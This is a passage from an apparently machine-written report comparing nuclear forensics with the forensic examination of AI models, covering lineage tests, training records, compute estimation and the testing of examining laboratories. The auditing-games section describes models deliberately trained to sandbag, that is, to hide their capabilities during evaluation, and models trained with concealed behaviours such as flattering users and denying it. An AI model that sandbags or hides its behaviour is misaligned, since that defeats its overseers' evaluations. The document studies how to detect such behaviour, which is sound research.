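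Distillation can also hide a lot of compute. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds two operations per teacher weight to its compute estimate for every token the teacher scores. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion weights scores one trillion tokens for a student with eight billion. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but running the teacher takes 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup>, nearly three times as much. The student's size and token count reveal only the smaller amount. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher.

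### Proving a training run from records

A developer who keeps good records can show inspectors what D was, but the inspectors then have to check that the records are genuine. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed doing this with a training transcript, which contains the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints.

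A dishonest developer could try to write a false history for an existing model. The crudest way is to declare the finished weights as the starting point. Subtler ways are to choose a supposedly random starting point close to the finished weights, or to craft training examples that push the weights in the desired direction. Having the developer commit in advance to a random seed, a number that fixes both the starting weights and the order of the data, would make it much harder to pass off a secretly pretrained model as one trained from scratch.

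The inspectors can then choose part of the run, load the checkpoint from its start, and repeat the training on the declared data. The result should be close to the next checkpoint, but it will not match exactly because small variations in hardware make every run slightly different. The inspectors therefore compare the difference between the two with the distance the weights moved during that part of the run.

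Repeating the whole run would be far too expensive. Choi and colleagues therefore added a cheaper test that inspectors can apply to every part. For each training text, they calculate:

M = (average loss on texts outside the training data) − (loss on this text)

M typically jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on the text, and then declines. If the developer skipped some of the declared data, too many of the declared texts will show no jump. The researchers found this pattern in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to a billion weights. Banaei and colleagues saw the same fading in their experiment. Documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. Checkpoints are useful because they preserve evidence that later training mostly erases.

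These checks can use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the checks are not provably secure, and that a developer could swap a few documents undetected. The inspectors must also see the training data and the weights, which companies and governments may refuse to allow.

A genuine transcript covers only the run it describes, so a developer could still have trained another model in secret. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that the software built into AI chips occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask for a transcript of the run that produced each saved copy. A copy with no matching transcript would be evidence of an undeclared run. The scheme also requires governments to track chips from the factory, so that nobody can train on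 hidden ones.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a related approach called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify the entries, partly by rerunning some of the work. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The rerunning would have to happen in a data centre that all sides trust with their secrets. Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the mechanisms they reviewed needed years of development. Shavit also noted that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many of them without the security features his scheme requires.

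## Which nuclear signatures have a counterpart in a trained model?

Examiners can often tell whether two AI models are related, but they have no validated way to tell from the weights how much compute was used to train either one. This difference may arise because lineage tests use comparative signatures, and many published models can serve as references. Estimating training compute from the weights alone would require either a predictive signature or a large set of reference models whose compute is reliably known, and examiners have neither.

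Nobody seems to have published a signature-by-signature comparison of the two fields. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI versions of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. The three she discusses in detail are a database of public information, voluntary reporting, and inventories of nuclear material, which would become inventories of hardware. None of the three involves inferring an object's history from its composition.

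The facts in the table below come from published work on nuclear materials and on trained models. The pairings and the sorting of model features into comparative and predictive are inferences.

| Nuclear signature | Possible counterpart in a model | What the counterpart could reveal | How it can mislead | Kind of model signature | Tested on models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotopic composition | Inherited weight patterns | Descent from shared weights | Disguised copies; reuse of only some layers | Comparative | Yes, with strong results |
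| Trace impurities | Rare tokens and memorised text | Sources of training data | Text that also appears elsewhere; borrowed tokenizers | Mostly comparative | Yes, with mixed results |
| Grain shape | Architecture and numerical format | Design and software | Copied designs; converted files | Comparative | Not as evidence of origin |
| Age since purification | Knowledge cutoff | A date after which some training took place | Later fine-tuning; old data | Predictive | Yes, partly against developers' stated dates |
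| Match to a reference sample | Match to a known model | Which model or family it belongs to | Gaps and errors in the library | Comparative | Yes, with strong results |
| Exposure in a reactor | Training compute | Whether a run exceeded a limit | Differences in data and method | Would need to be predictive | No validated method |

### Isotopes and inherited weights

Uranium's history in reactors and enrichment plants determines its isotopic composition, which ordinary chemical processing barely changes. Some isotopic differences also survive enrichment. The APS and AAAS working group simulated uranium recovered from two types of reactor, one of which left 1.68 times as much uranium-232 as the other. After simulated enrichment from about 0.6% to 93% uranium-235, the ratio was still 1.64.

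A model's random starting weights and pretraining leave a pattern in its weights that usually survives fine-tuning, though no physical law guarantees this. The pattern survives because fine-tuning tends to change the weights only slightly, so a developer who retrained a model heavily enough might erase it.

Two models can share a pattern without one descending from the other. Many networks consist of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports that training gives such networks a common structure whether or not they are related. Thakur and Khoury subtract that structure and compare what remains to produce a score. On GPT-2 and a set of simpler networks, the score perfectly separated descendants from both independent and distilled models. The descendants included models that had been fine-tuned, pruned by removing weights,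 or quantized by storing the weights less precisely. Thakur and Khoury set the score's threshold using models known to be independent, so even a comparison of two models depends on a reference collection.

Unlike weights, isotopes can be informative without a reference sample. When police in the Australian state of Victoria raided an illegal drug laboratory, they found two uranium powders containing only 0.44% and 0.41% uranium-235, along with some uranium-236. Keegan, Kristo and colleagues (2016), in an overview also titled *Nuclear Forensics*, report that scientists ruled out Australia as the source because it has no enrichment plants. A weight pattern becomes evidence of origin only when another model has the same pattern.

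The mix of training data may be a more literal counterpart of isotopic composition, since both are sets of proportions. *WARP* (2026) presents a method of estimating this mix from a model's weights. Its best version had a mean error of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2 Small. Both are small language models, and the list of possible data sources was known, so the method may not work on a frontier model whose possible sources are unknown. It also needs a reference checkpoint, and it is often unclear which one to use.

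### Impurities, grains and a jar of uranium

Some impurities in uranium come from the ore and others from processing. Rare earth elements are especially useful for tracing the ore because they are so similar chemically that processing removes them in roughly equal proportions, leaving their relative amounts much as they were. Memorised text and traces of unusual tokens can likewise survive a model's later training, especially if the text was repeated or appeared late in training, and can help identify a source of the training data. Investigators may pick the wrong source when the same text was available from several places, just as they may when an impurity could have come from the ore or from a factory's pipes.

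Developers can also add such traces on purpose. Staeves and colleagues list provenance markings among the evidence an investigator might find, including artificial, abnormal examples that a company trains its model to memorise. If a company keeps its marking secret, finding it in someone else's model is much better evidence of a link between the two models than finding a passage from Wikipedia.

A model's architecture and numerical format are a weaker counterpart to the shape of uranium grains, because a developer chooses them, while processing conditions fix grain shape. Staeves and colleagues note that the version and configuration of the training software can indicate how someone built a model. However, nine of the 21 models in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment had the same architecture as Llama 2 but independent weights, so a matching architecture is poor evidence of shared origin.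 Numerical format is even poorer evidence, because anyone with the model file can change it.

One Australian case shows how examiners handle signatures that disagree. In 2009 police found uranium ore concentrate in another illegal drug laboratory. Keegan and colleagues report that its strontium and lead isotopes and its pattern of rare earths matched material from Mary Kathleen, a closed Australian mine. But under an electron microscope its grains looked quite different from those of a reference sample from the mine. The thorium date, January 1964, was possible but suspiciously early, because the impurities suggested that the mine had made the material later, after changing one of its chemicals. The container was a Vegemite jar made between 1956 and 1991, which fitted an Australian origin. The examiners gave more weight to the isotopes and rare earths, which processing barely alters, than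 to the grains and the date.

*Analytical Challenges in Detecting Undeclared Nuclear Activities* (Hutcheon, 2010) describes combining isotopes, impurities, age and grain size into a fingerprint of a particular facility. Model examiners could combine features too, but they would have to avoid counting the same evidence several times. A fine-tuned model may inherit its weight pattern, architecture, tokenizer and memorised text from one parent, in which case matches on all four would reflect the same fact about its history.

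### Age and the knowledge cutoff

The closest counterpart of a thorium date in a model is the knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest events the model learned about in training. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cutoff by asking models about recent events, and checks the results by hand and against what developers had disclosed.

This signature is predictive because nobody can train a model on reports of an event that has not happened. If a model without search tools knows the unexpected details of an event in March 2026, some of its training took place after that event. The examiner needs a reliable record of the news but no reference model. Like a thorium date, the result is a maximum age, here the time since the model's last training. This could matter if an agreement banned certain training runs from a particular date.

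The opposite inference, from missing knowledge to an early training date, is much weaker. A model with no information from after 2023 may have been trained in 2026 on old data. A developer can also change how old a model appears. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned models to answer as of a chosen year. It also gives an example of how such a disguise might fail. If a prompt sets the date as 2019 and asks when the Tokyo Olympics will be held, the model should answer 2020, but it may answer 2021 because its training data covered the postponement.

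Both uranium and models can also have more than one date. In an international exercise, laboratories got a date of May 2003 from the thorium in pieces of highly enriched uranium metal and a date of 1976 from the protactinium. The 2003 date was correct for the last casting, which had removed the thorium but left some protactinium behind. A model pretrained on data up to 2023 and fine-tuned on a few documents from 2026 might similarly have thorough knowledge up to 2023 and patchy knowledge up to 2026. An examiner who reported only one date would miss part of the model's history.

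### Open-weight models as a reference library

Interpreting nuclear signatures is "a comparative discipline", according to the IAEA's *Identification of High Confidence Nuclear Forensics Signatures* (2017), and it depends on access to known samples. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likens national nuclear forensics libraries to the DNA databases that police search for suspects, but states keep most of their nuclear samples and data to themselves.

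Examiners of AI models can download many of their reference models. Anyone can compare a suspect model with the published Llama models and share the result, and critics can repeat the comparison. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier "atlas" of open models, built from developers' documentation and the distances between models' weights. Researchers can search it for similar models and signs of common origin.

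References are also useful after an examiner has identified the parent model. *The Reference Matters* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from the same parent become easier to tell apart if the examiner first subtracts the parent's weights, leaving only what later training changed. Nuclear examiners have no equivalent step, since they cannot subtract the original ore from a lump of metal.

Such a library has a serious gap. Leading companies keep the weights of many of their most capable models private, and a state that broke an agreement would not publish its secret model. The labels may also be wrong, since most come from developers' own accounts.

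Investigators can sometimes link two samples to each other without a reference library. Bulgarian customs officers found four grams of highly enriched uranium in 1999, and French police found half a gram in Paris in 2001. Laboratories measured about 72.7% uranium-235 and 12.1% uranium-236 in the first sample, and 72.6% and 12.2% in the second. This very unusual composition suggested a common source, while thorium dates about a year apart suggested separate batches. Examiners could likewise link two leaked models to each other without knowing who trained the original.

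### Why compute has no clock

The nearest nuclear equivalent of training compute is burnup, a measure of how much reactor fuel has been used. Burnup affects the mix of isotopes in the fuel's plutonium, and physicists can calculate the effect for a given reactor from measured reaction rates. When workers at the Hanford site in Washington State dug up a safe containing a bottle of old plutonium, scientists used the plutonium's isotopes and a model of burnup to trace it to the X-10 reactor in Tennessee.

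A predictive signature of compute would need some feature of the weights that changed with each operation in a known way. Weight decay comes closest, at least in form. Suppose a token never appears in the training data, and its row of input weights changes only through weight decay. If η is the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), λ is the strength of the decay and both stay constant, the fraction of the row's original size left after T steps is:

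(1 − ηλ)<sup>T</sup> ≈ exp(−ηλT)

This has the same form as radioactive decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, the row halves in size about every 23,100 steps. But the half-life depends on settings the developer chose, and with λ = 0.01 it would be about 231,000 steps. An examiner would also need to know the row's starting size, any changes in the learning rate, and how many tokens the developer used per step. This example is an inference from how weight decay works, and there appears to be no published test of it as a way to measure training.

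The mathematics of random matrices offers another candidate. A weight matrix stretches inputs by different amounts in different directions. For a large matrix of independent random numbers with variance σ², n rows and m columns, with m no larger than n, the squared stretches divided by n should lie between:

σ²(1 − √(m/n))² and σ²(1 + √(m/n))²

If the matrix has four times as many rows as columns, the range is 0.25σ² to 2.25σ². Values far outside it indicate that the matrix is no longer random, so they are a predictive signature of whether training has occurred. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* also cites research that uses the spread of these values to judge how well developers trained a model, without access to data. But training quality is different from training compute, since better data can improve quality without extra compute.

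The distance the weights moved is no better as a measure of compute. In some kinds of fine-tuning, the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small added set. *Hugging Carbon* accounts for the frozen weights in its estimates because the computer still uses them at every step. An examiner who looked only at the weights that changed would miss the compute that the frozen weights require.

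Researchers could instead try training a program on many models with known compute and using it to estimate the compute of new ones. They would need accurate figures for models of similar size and training method, but published figures often aren't comparable. *Limite 1B*, for example, describes its numbers as estimates rather than measured totals, leaves out reinforcement learning for its own model, and counts only a later stage of training for another.

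### Weights obey no conservation law

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects to nuclear comparisons on the grounds that inspectors can measure isotopic ratios but "AI capabilities have no equivalent." Evaluators can show that a model has an ability but can't prove that it lacks one. Model forensics partly avoids this problem because it concerns how someone made a model rather than what the model can do. But physical laws constrain nuclear evidence in ways that they don't constrain a model's weights.

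For example, a smuggler could mix one part of 93% enriched uranium with about 27 parts of natural uranium to make it look like 4% reactor fuel. If the enriched uranium came from reprocessed fuel and contained 1.26% uranium-236, as in one of the APS and AAAS simulations, the mixture would still be about 0.045% uranium-236. Fuel enriched directly from natural uranium would contain almost none. Mixing dilutes the uranium-236 without destroying it. Nothing in a model is conserved in this way, and in principle very different training runs could produce the same weights.

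A model's weights contain far more information than isotope measurements do. A uranium analysis might give half a dozen isotope ratios, while a model with eight billion weights stored at 16 bits each contains 128 billion bits. A single layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits, so coincidence is not a plausible explanation if two models share an order. Because the units are interchangeable, Zhu and colleagues' permutation test also has an exact error rate that doesn't depend on any law of physics.

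This reply is convincing for lineage. It doesn't help with compute, because more numbers are useful only if examiners know how compute affects them.

### Weights are easy to alter

Changing the mix of isotopes in a kilogram of uranium requires an enrichment plant or a reactor, unless the owner dilutes it with other uranium. A developer, however, can reorder a model's hidden units or convert its numerical format on an ordinary computer. Ahmed cites methods that locate individual facts in a model's weights and edit them. Other nuclear signatures are easier to change than isotopes, since a smuggler could add impurities or heat a powder to change its grains.

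However, a developer who wants to hide a model's origin also wants the model to keep working, which limits what she can change. Thakur and Khoury tried disguises that change the weights but not the model's behaviour. Older methods of comparing weights became less reliable or failed, but the score from their own method did not change. A more thorough disguise might require long retraining or distillation into a new model, and inspectors might detect the computing used to do it.

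Nobody seems to have measured how much compute it would take to remove every trace of lineage, however. A method published in 2024 withstood simple disguises, but Zhu and colleagues then found other disguises that defeated it. Someone may also find a way to defeat the current tests. Nuclear examiners, by contrast, don't have to worry that a smuggler will discover a cheap new way to remove uranium-236 without industrial equipment.

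### Weights can be copied perfectly

When highly enriched uranium leaves the plant that produced it, the plant no longer has it, whereas a model's weights can be copied and held in many places at once. If inspectors find a forbidden model in a state's data centre, the state may have trained it, or may have stolen or downloaded it after someone else trained it, perhaps in another country. The weights alone don't show where the training took place. Inspectors would need evidence such as chip records, electricity use or training checkpoints, though the checkpoints could be copies too.

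Perfect copying also gives model examiners an advantage. Some nuclear tests use up material, and two pieces of the same sample may differ. Model examiners can give every laboratory an identical file and repeat a test as often as they like without damaging the evidence. Sensitivity to tiny differences is a drawback for nuclear measurements, but here it lets examiners confirm that files are identical by comparing their hashes.

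An accused developer could therefore check the examiners' calculations on exactly the same evidence. But repeating a calculation does not test the assumptions behind it, and matching hashes cannot show that the model the developer handed over is the one it uses.

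## How are nuclear laboratories tested, and could AI laboratories be tested the same way?

An analyst who reports highly enriched uranium in a swipe sample can start an international dispute, so the IAEA has to know how often its laboratories are wrong. It finds out partly by sending them samples whose contents it knows. Anyone who accuses a developer of secretly copying a model or exceeding a compute limit would need a similar record of accuracy, and no AI forensics laboratory appears to have one.

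### Who analyses the swipes

The IAEA's Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) has 26 qualified laboratories, according to the agency's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). They are in 13 member states, including the United States, Russia and China, and at the European Commission. Britain has two, at Preston and at Aldermaston, where it has its nuclear weapons establishment, according to UKNNL (2026), which runs the Preston laboratory. The University of Western Australia's laboratory joined in 2012, and Microscopy Australia describes it as the network's only university laboratory qualified to analyse environmental samples. Even after doubling its capacity, it could analyse only 40 samples a year.

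Published counts of the network's laboratories differ because they cover different years and different work. Some members analyse environmental samples, while others measure the gram-sized uranium samples that inspectors take to check a state's accounts. For environmental samples, the IAEA counted 18 outside laboratories in 2017, and Wagman gives 16 for 2021. Another IAEA article, also from 2021, mentions 24 partner laboratories in 11 countries. That article is about environmental sampling, but its figure probably covers the whole network, which had 25 laboratories in 2024 and 26 in 2025.

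A new laboratory typically takes two to five years to qualify for the IAEA's network, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). The agency asks member states to suggest laboratories that already have suitable facilities, methods and experience. It urgently needs more laboratories because inspectors now collect about 600 environmental samples a year, twice as many as a decade earlier, and its own laboratory can handle at most a fifth of them. The average sample takes a month longer to process than it did in 2019.

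After laboratories qualify, the agency keeps checking them by hiding test samples among the real ones. The coded labels hide both the country and the place of collection, so analysts cannot tell from them which cloths are tests. The results therefore reflect a laboratory's everyday work, not the extra care analysts might take if they knew they were being tested.

The codes also make it harder for analysts to favour an ally or harm a rival, though an experienced analyst might still recognise a particular plant from an unusual mix of isotopes.

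Using at least two laboratories is a further check, but they don't always repeat the same measurement. Often one does the particle analysis and the other does the bulk analysis. Even when both use the same method, two cloths from the same wall carry different dust, so a disagreement doesn't prove that either laboratory made a mistake. The agency does not consider the quality problem solved, and *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* still lists the ability to assure the quality of particle analysis across the network among the agency's priorities.

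### Particles with known answers

Laboratories also take part in open comparisons, in which they know that the samples are a test but don't know the right answers. In *NUSIMEP-7*, Truyens, Stefaniak and colleagues (2011) report on one that the European Commission organised. They made the test particles by releasing uranium hexafluoride of certified composition into moist air, much as particles form when an enrichment plant leaks. The particles settled on small graphite discs, and each participant received two discs.

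One disc carried uranium with about 0.9% uranium-235. The other carried a mixture of that uranium and a second kind with about 3.3% uranium-235. Participants had to identify which disc held the mixture and measure ten particles of each kind of uranium. Fourteen institutes, seven of them NWAL laboratories, submitted 17 sets of results, because some used more than one method.

The organisers scored each result with:

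z = (x − X) / σ

Here x is the laboratory's result, X is the certified value and σ is a margin that the organisers set. A score between −2 and 2 was satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction was unsatisfactory. For the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238, σ was 0.5% of the certified value, so a satisfactory result had to be within 1%. The IAEA wanted this accuracy from its own network. The table shows the share of satisfactory results:

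| Ratio | Allowed error | Disc with one kind | Mixed disc, 0.9% kind | Mixed disc, 3.3% kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 to uranium-238 | 1% | 47% | 41% | 35% |
| Uranium-234 to uranium-238 | 5% | 67% | 55% | 82% |
| Uranium-236 to uranium-238 | 100% | 73% | 80% | 82% |

The first row looks worst mainly because its limit was the strictest. A laboratory could report twice the true share of uranium-236 and still pass, yet about a fifth to a quarter of the results failed. All 17 entries included the uranium-235 ratio, but only 10 to 12 received scores for the rarer isotopes.

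Most of these failures would not have led to a false accusation. A laboratory that measures 3.4% when the true value is 3.3% has failed the test, but nobody would mistake its result for bomb material. But one participant reported ratios between 10 and 100,000 times too high. Errors that large may come from a mistake in the calculation or the paperwork, and a test of the instrument alone would not detect them.

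A second score, called zeta, tests whether a laboratory is honest about its own uncertainty:

zeta = (x − X) / √(u² + U²)

Here u is the standard uncertainty the laboratory states for its result, and U is the much smaller uncertainty of the certified value. Suppose the true ratio is 0.00907 and a laboratory reports 0.00920, which gives a z-score of about 2.8. With a stated uncertainty of 0.0001, its zeta score is about 1.3, which is satisfactory, but with 0.00002 it is over 6. The measurement is equally wrong in both cases, but the smaller stated uncertainty also misleads anyone who relies on it. For the 3.3% uranium, eight of the 17 entries had unsatisfactory zeta scores.

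The organisers also checked the test samples by measuring one disc from each batch of six. The uranium-235 ratio seemed to vary between discs by about 0.64%, more than the 0.5% margin used to score laboratories. The organisers attributed this to the limited precision of their checking method, and accepted the discs because every batch's average was within 1% of the certified value. This was reasonable, but a laboratory's narrow failure might still have been due to its disc.

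Such comparisons can also show which equipment works best. Three laboratories used the newer, larger kind of secondary ion mass spectrometer, and all three did extremely well. By 2019 the organisers also had better test samples. *Certification of a Uranium Micro-particle Reference Material* (Richter, Venchiarutti and colleagues, 2019) describes certified particles about one micrometre across. They were made for a later comparison, for which 30 laboratories registered.

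### Exercises with invented crimes

Forensic laboratories must choose what to measure and then measure it accurately. The Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group, an informal group of specialists founded in 1996, tests both skills in its Collaborative Materials Exercises (CMX). CMX-8, which ended in May 2026, was the largest so far, with 27 laboratories and 17 law enforcement agencies, according to PNNL (2026), an American national laboratory that helps run the exercises.

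The participants investigated two fictional crime scenes and four materials containing uranium. They had to report after 24 hours, one week and two months. An optional part included ordinary evidence such as shell casings, fingerprints, torn tape and chinchilla hair. The next exercise should start in the autumn of 2028.

The organisers prefer materials from real nuclear production to the very pure ones that laboratories use for calibration. Schwantes, Mayer and colleagues explain in *Nuclear Forensics International Technical Working Group (ITWG) Exercise Task Group* (2013) that production leaves irregularities that may indicate a material's history. A pure sample would test the instruments but give examiners little to interpret.

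The fifth exercise, completed in 2017, would have misled any laboratory that relied on average isotopic composition. Taylor, Higginson and colleagues describe it in *State of practice and emerging application of analytical techniques* (*Journal of Radioanalytical and Nuclear Chemistry*, 2019). Each laboratory received two uranium oxide pellets that averaged 1% uranium-235. A French manufacturer made both from the same two powders, one enriched to 4.5% and one depleted to 0.3%, but pressed the pellets differently. In pellet B the two powders remained in separate patches.

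Most laboratories correctly measured the pellets' average compositions, which were too similar to tell the pellets apart. They noticed differences in size, surface, pores and cracks, and most concluded that the pellets came from different processes. Small differences in iron, nickel and other trace metals supported this conclusion. The few laboratories that measured individual particles found that pellet B was a blend. One reported that about 10% of the pellet's particles were enriched and 90% were depleted. The recipe requires about 17% enriched powder by weight, so counting particles revealed the blend but gave only a rough estimate of its proportions.

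The thorium dates that eleven laboratories calculated also agreed well with March 2012, when the manufacturer processed the powders. The manufacturer pressed the pellets two years later, which does not affect these dates. The usual assumption that no thorium remained after processing evidently held here.

The laboratories had the most trouble with aluminium. The manufacturer had added aluminium oxide, but the laboratories' results were too inconsistent to help compare the pellets, perhaps because some laboratories had not fully dissolved their samples. Measured densities for pellet A were lower than the manufacturer's. Even for simple weighing, the laboratories' stated uncertainties varied 200-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.02 grams.

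The paper identifies laboratories only by flower names such as Peony and Tulip, which makes it easier for them to take part and admit mistakes. Jon Schwantes, a coordinator of the exercises, says in PNNL (2022) that they evaluate the whole community and not any one laboratory. In the round PNNL describes, 20 laboratories examined metal ingots dusted with plutonium, and nearly half could recover fingerprints from radioactive evidence, which few could do in the past. An outsider can therefore learn what the field can do, but not which laboratory to trust in a dispute. The IAEA's own checks on its network are better suited to judging individual laboratories.

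### Auditing games

The closest thing in AI to these tests is an auditing game, in which one team trains models with a hidden property and another tries to find it. So far the hidden property has usually been a behavior rather than a training history.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that resembles a laboratory test in several ways. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is during an evaluation. A red team of three or four people trained five models, some of which sandbagged. The others did not, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size examined the models without knowing how they had been trained, and a referee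 judged the blue team's findings.

To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any innocent one was. It also had to give evidence that the referee could follow. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three innocent ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models further, which helped it identify the sandbagging model it had missed, but it still classified only two of the five correctly.

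The researchers acknowledge that one blue team and ten models, including those in an easier practice game, are too few to estimate error rates. The red team also designed the models to fool the blue team, so the game tested the worst case. Its most useful feature for model forensics is the innocent decoys, because without them a team could get a perfect score by flagging every model. Earlier blinded games in this field lacked such decoys.

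*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection of test models, has this weakness. It contains 56 versions of one of Meta's Llama models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and not to admit it. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version by questioning it and then making ten guesses. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

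The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. This rose to 58% with the best extra tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to complete. Tools that examined the target's internals generally helped less, and one of them lowered the success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the investigator failed to use it. A test for AI laboratories should therefore cover the whole investigation, including how people or AI systems interpret the measurements.

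The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of attempts when a model had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but helped much less when the model had learned it from example conversations. If every test model is trained the same way, a laboratory may learn to recognise the training method. Nuclear exercises reduce a similar risk by using materials from different production processes.

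As with the uranium discs, somebody has to check that each test model matches its label. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria set in advance. A model had to show its hidden behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an ordinary model did. Seven passed. The other six may still have the behaviour in a weaker form, but an examiner should not lose marks for missing it.

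### A test of training history

In a similar test, examiners could try to reconstruct how a model was trained. An organiser would train a set of models, keep complete records and write a declaration for each one. Some declarations would be true, and others would leave out an earlier model, a dataset or part of the compute. Before the organiser sent out the models, a second team would use the records to rerun parts of the training and confirm that each model's recorded history was correct.

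The organiser would then give several teams identical copies of the weights and declarations, under codes and with no contact between the teams. As in the nuclear exercises, the teams could report after a day, a week and two months. The early reports would show what examiners can responsibly tell a government that wants a quick answer.

The organiser should score teams separately on lineage, data and compute, just as nuclear laboratories receive a separate score for each isotope ratio. Otherwise a team that is excellent at tracing lineage could gain an undeserved reputation for estimating compute. Teams should also be free to answer "cannot tell", but the organiser should report how often they do, because a team could avoid false accusations simply by never reaching a conclusion, and its work would then be useless.

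For compute, a zeta score could compare logarithms, because the ratio between the estimate and the true value is what matters. Suppose a developer used 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and a team estimates 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>. The difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.41. If the team claimed an uncertainty of 10%, its score would be about −4, which is unsatisfactory. If it claimed an uncertainty of a factor of 1.5, its score would be about −1. Teams would probably do badly at first, because there is no validated method of estimating compute from weights alone, but the test would show whether their stated uncertainties were realistic.

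An organiser could start by using the existing *AuditBench* models as practice cases for lineage tests, because they have a documented parent and published training data. They would be unsuitable for a qualifying test because anyone can look up the answers.

### How many innocent models are enough?

Suppose a laboratory examines n innocent models and accuses none of them. If its true rate of false alarms is q, the chance of this result is (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

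q = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Innocent models, no false alarms | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that its false-alarm rate is below 1%, a laboratory needs to test about 300 models that are not copies without raising a false alarm, or about 470 if it raises one. The same calculation applies to detecting copies. A laboratory that catches all 29 disguised copies in a test has shown that it would catch at least 90% of copies like them.

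The models tested must be a fair sample of those the laboratory will face in practice, and the trials must be independent. Comparing models in pairs can make the number of independent trials look larger than it is. With 25 separately trained models there are 300 possible pairs, but each model appears in 24 of them, so one peculiar model could cause 24 false alarms. If each model appears in only one pair, there are just 12 pairs, and a laboratory that raises no false alarms in those 12 could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as 22%. Repeating a test on the same model doesn't add independent trials either. In *AuditBench*, the investigator made 16 attempts per model with each tool, which shows how consistent the investigator was.

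Some methods, such as Zhu and colleagues' permutation test, need fewer trials because part of their error rate can be calculated mathematically. A trial would still be worthwhile to find out how often a laboratory loads the wrong file, makes a programming error or uses the test on a model that violates the test's assumptions.

### The cost of a known history

Evaluating a lineage test requires both derived and independent models. A developer can produce many derived models at modest cost by fine-tuning copies of one model, but independent models are expensive because each normally needs its own pretraining run.

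Training 300 models with eight billion weights on one trillion tokens each would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would need more than five months at full speed. If the models had 70 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens each, the same chips would need about 60 years, and the largest models an agreement might cover are much larger still. An organiser could run most of the trials on small models, but a low error rate on those would not guarantee a low rate on large ones.

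Companies could reduce the cost by contributing models they have already trained, along with the training records. The nuclear exercises depend on similar help. A French state organisation provided the pellets for the fifth exercise, and IAEA member states supply reference materials for quality control. But someone would have to check the companies' records, and a company that expects to be examined one day has a reason to contribute easy or misleading cases.

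Testing also takes a lot of examiners' time. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, the blue team had 32 person-hours per model. At that rate, 300 models would take 9,600 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work for one person. Automated investigators can work much faster. The *AuditBench* experiments involved more than 11,000 investigations, with 16 attempts for each combination of 13 sets of tools and 56 models. But an automated investigator's test record applies only to that investigator, so a laboratory that replaces the underlying AI model should have to qualify again.

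### Laboratories that make the same mistake

If two laboratories each have a 1% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will accuse the same innocent developer only once in 10,000 cases. If all their errors come from a bug in software they share, this will happen once in 100 cases, and the second laboratory's agreement will make people more confident in the result without making it more reliable.

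Nuclear laboratories are partly protected from shared errors because they use different instruments. The 17 entries in the 2011 particle comparison used three kinds of mass spectrometry, and one used alpha spectrometry. The laboratories can still share errors, such as a wrong half-life or the assumption that purification removed all the thorium. AI examiners are more likely to share errors because the easiest way to set up a laboratory is to download someone else's code. Small choices in that code can greatly affect the results, as the formatting of questions did in Zhang, Safronov and Martin's comparison of methods.

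A network of AI laboratories could require at least one laboratory in each case to write its own software, and another to use a different kind of evidence. For a suspected copy, one team might compare the weights while another tests for traces of the original training order. Agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same program. The organiser could also include test models likely to expose known weaknesses in popular software, as the French pellets exposed the weakness of average isotope measurements.

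### Identical copies and hidden identities

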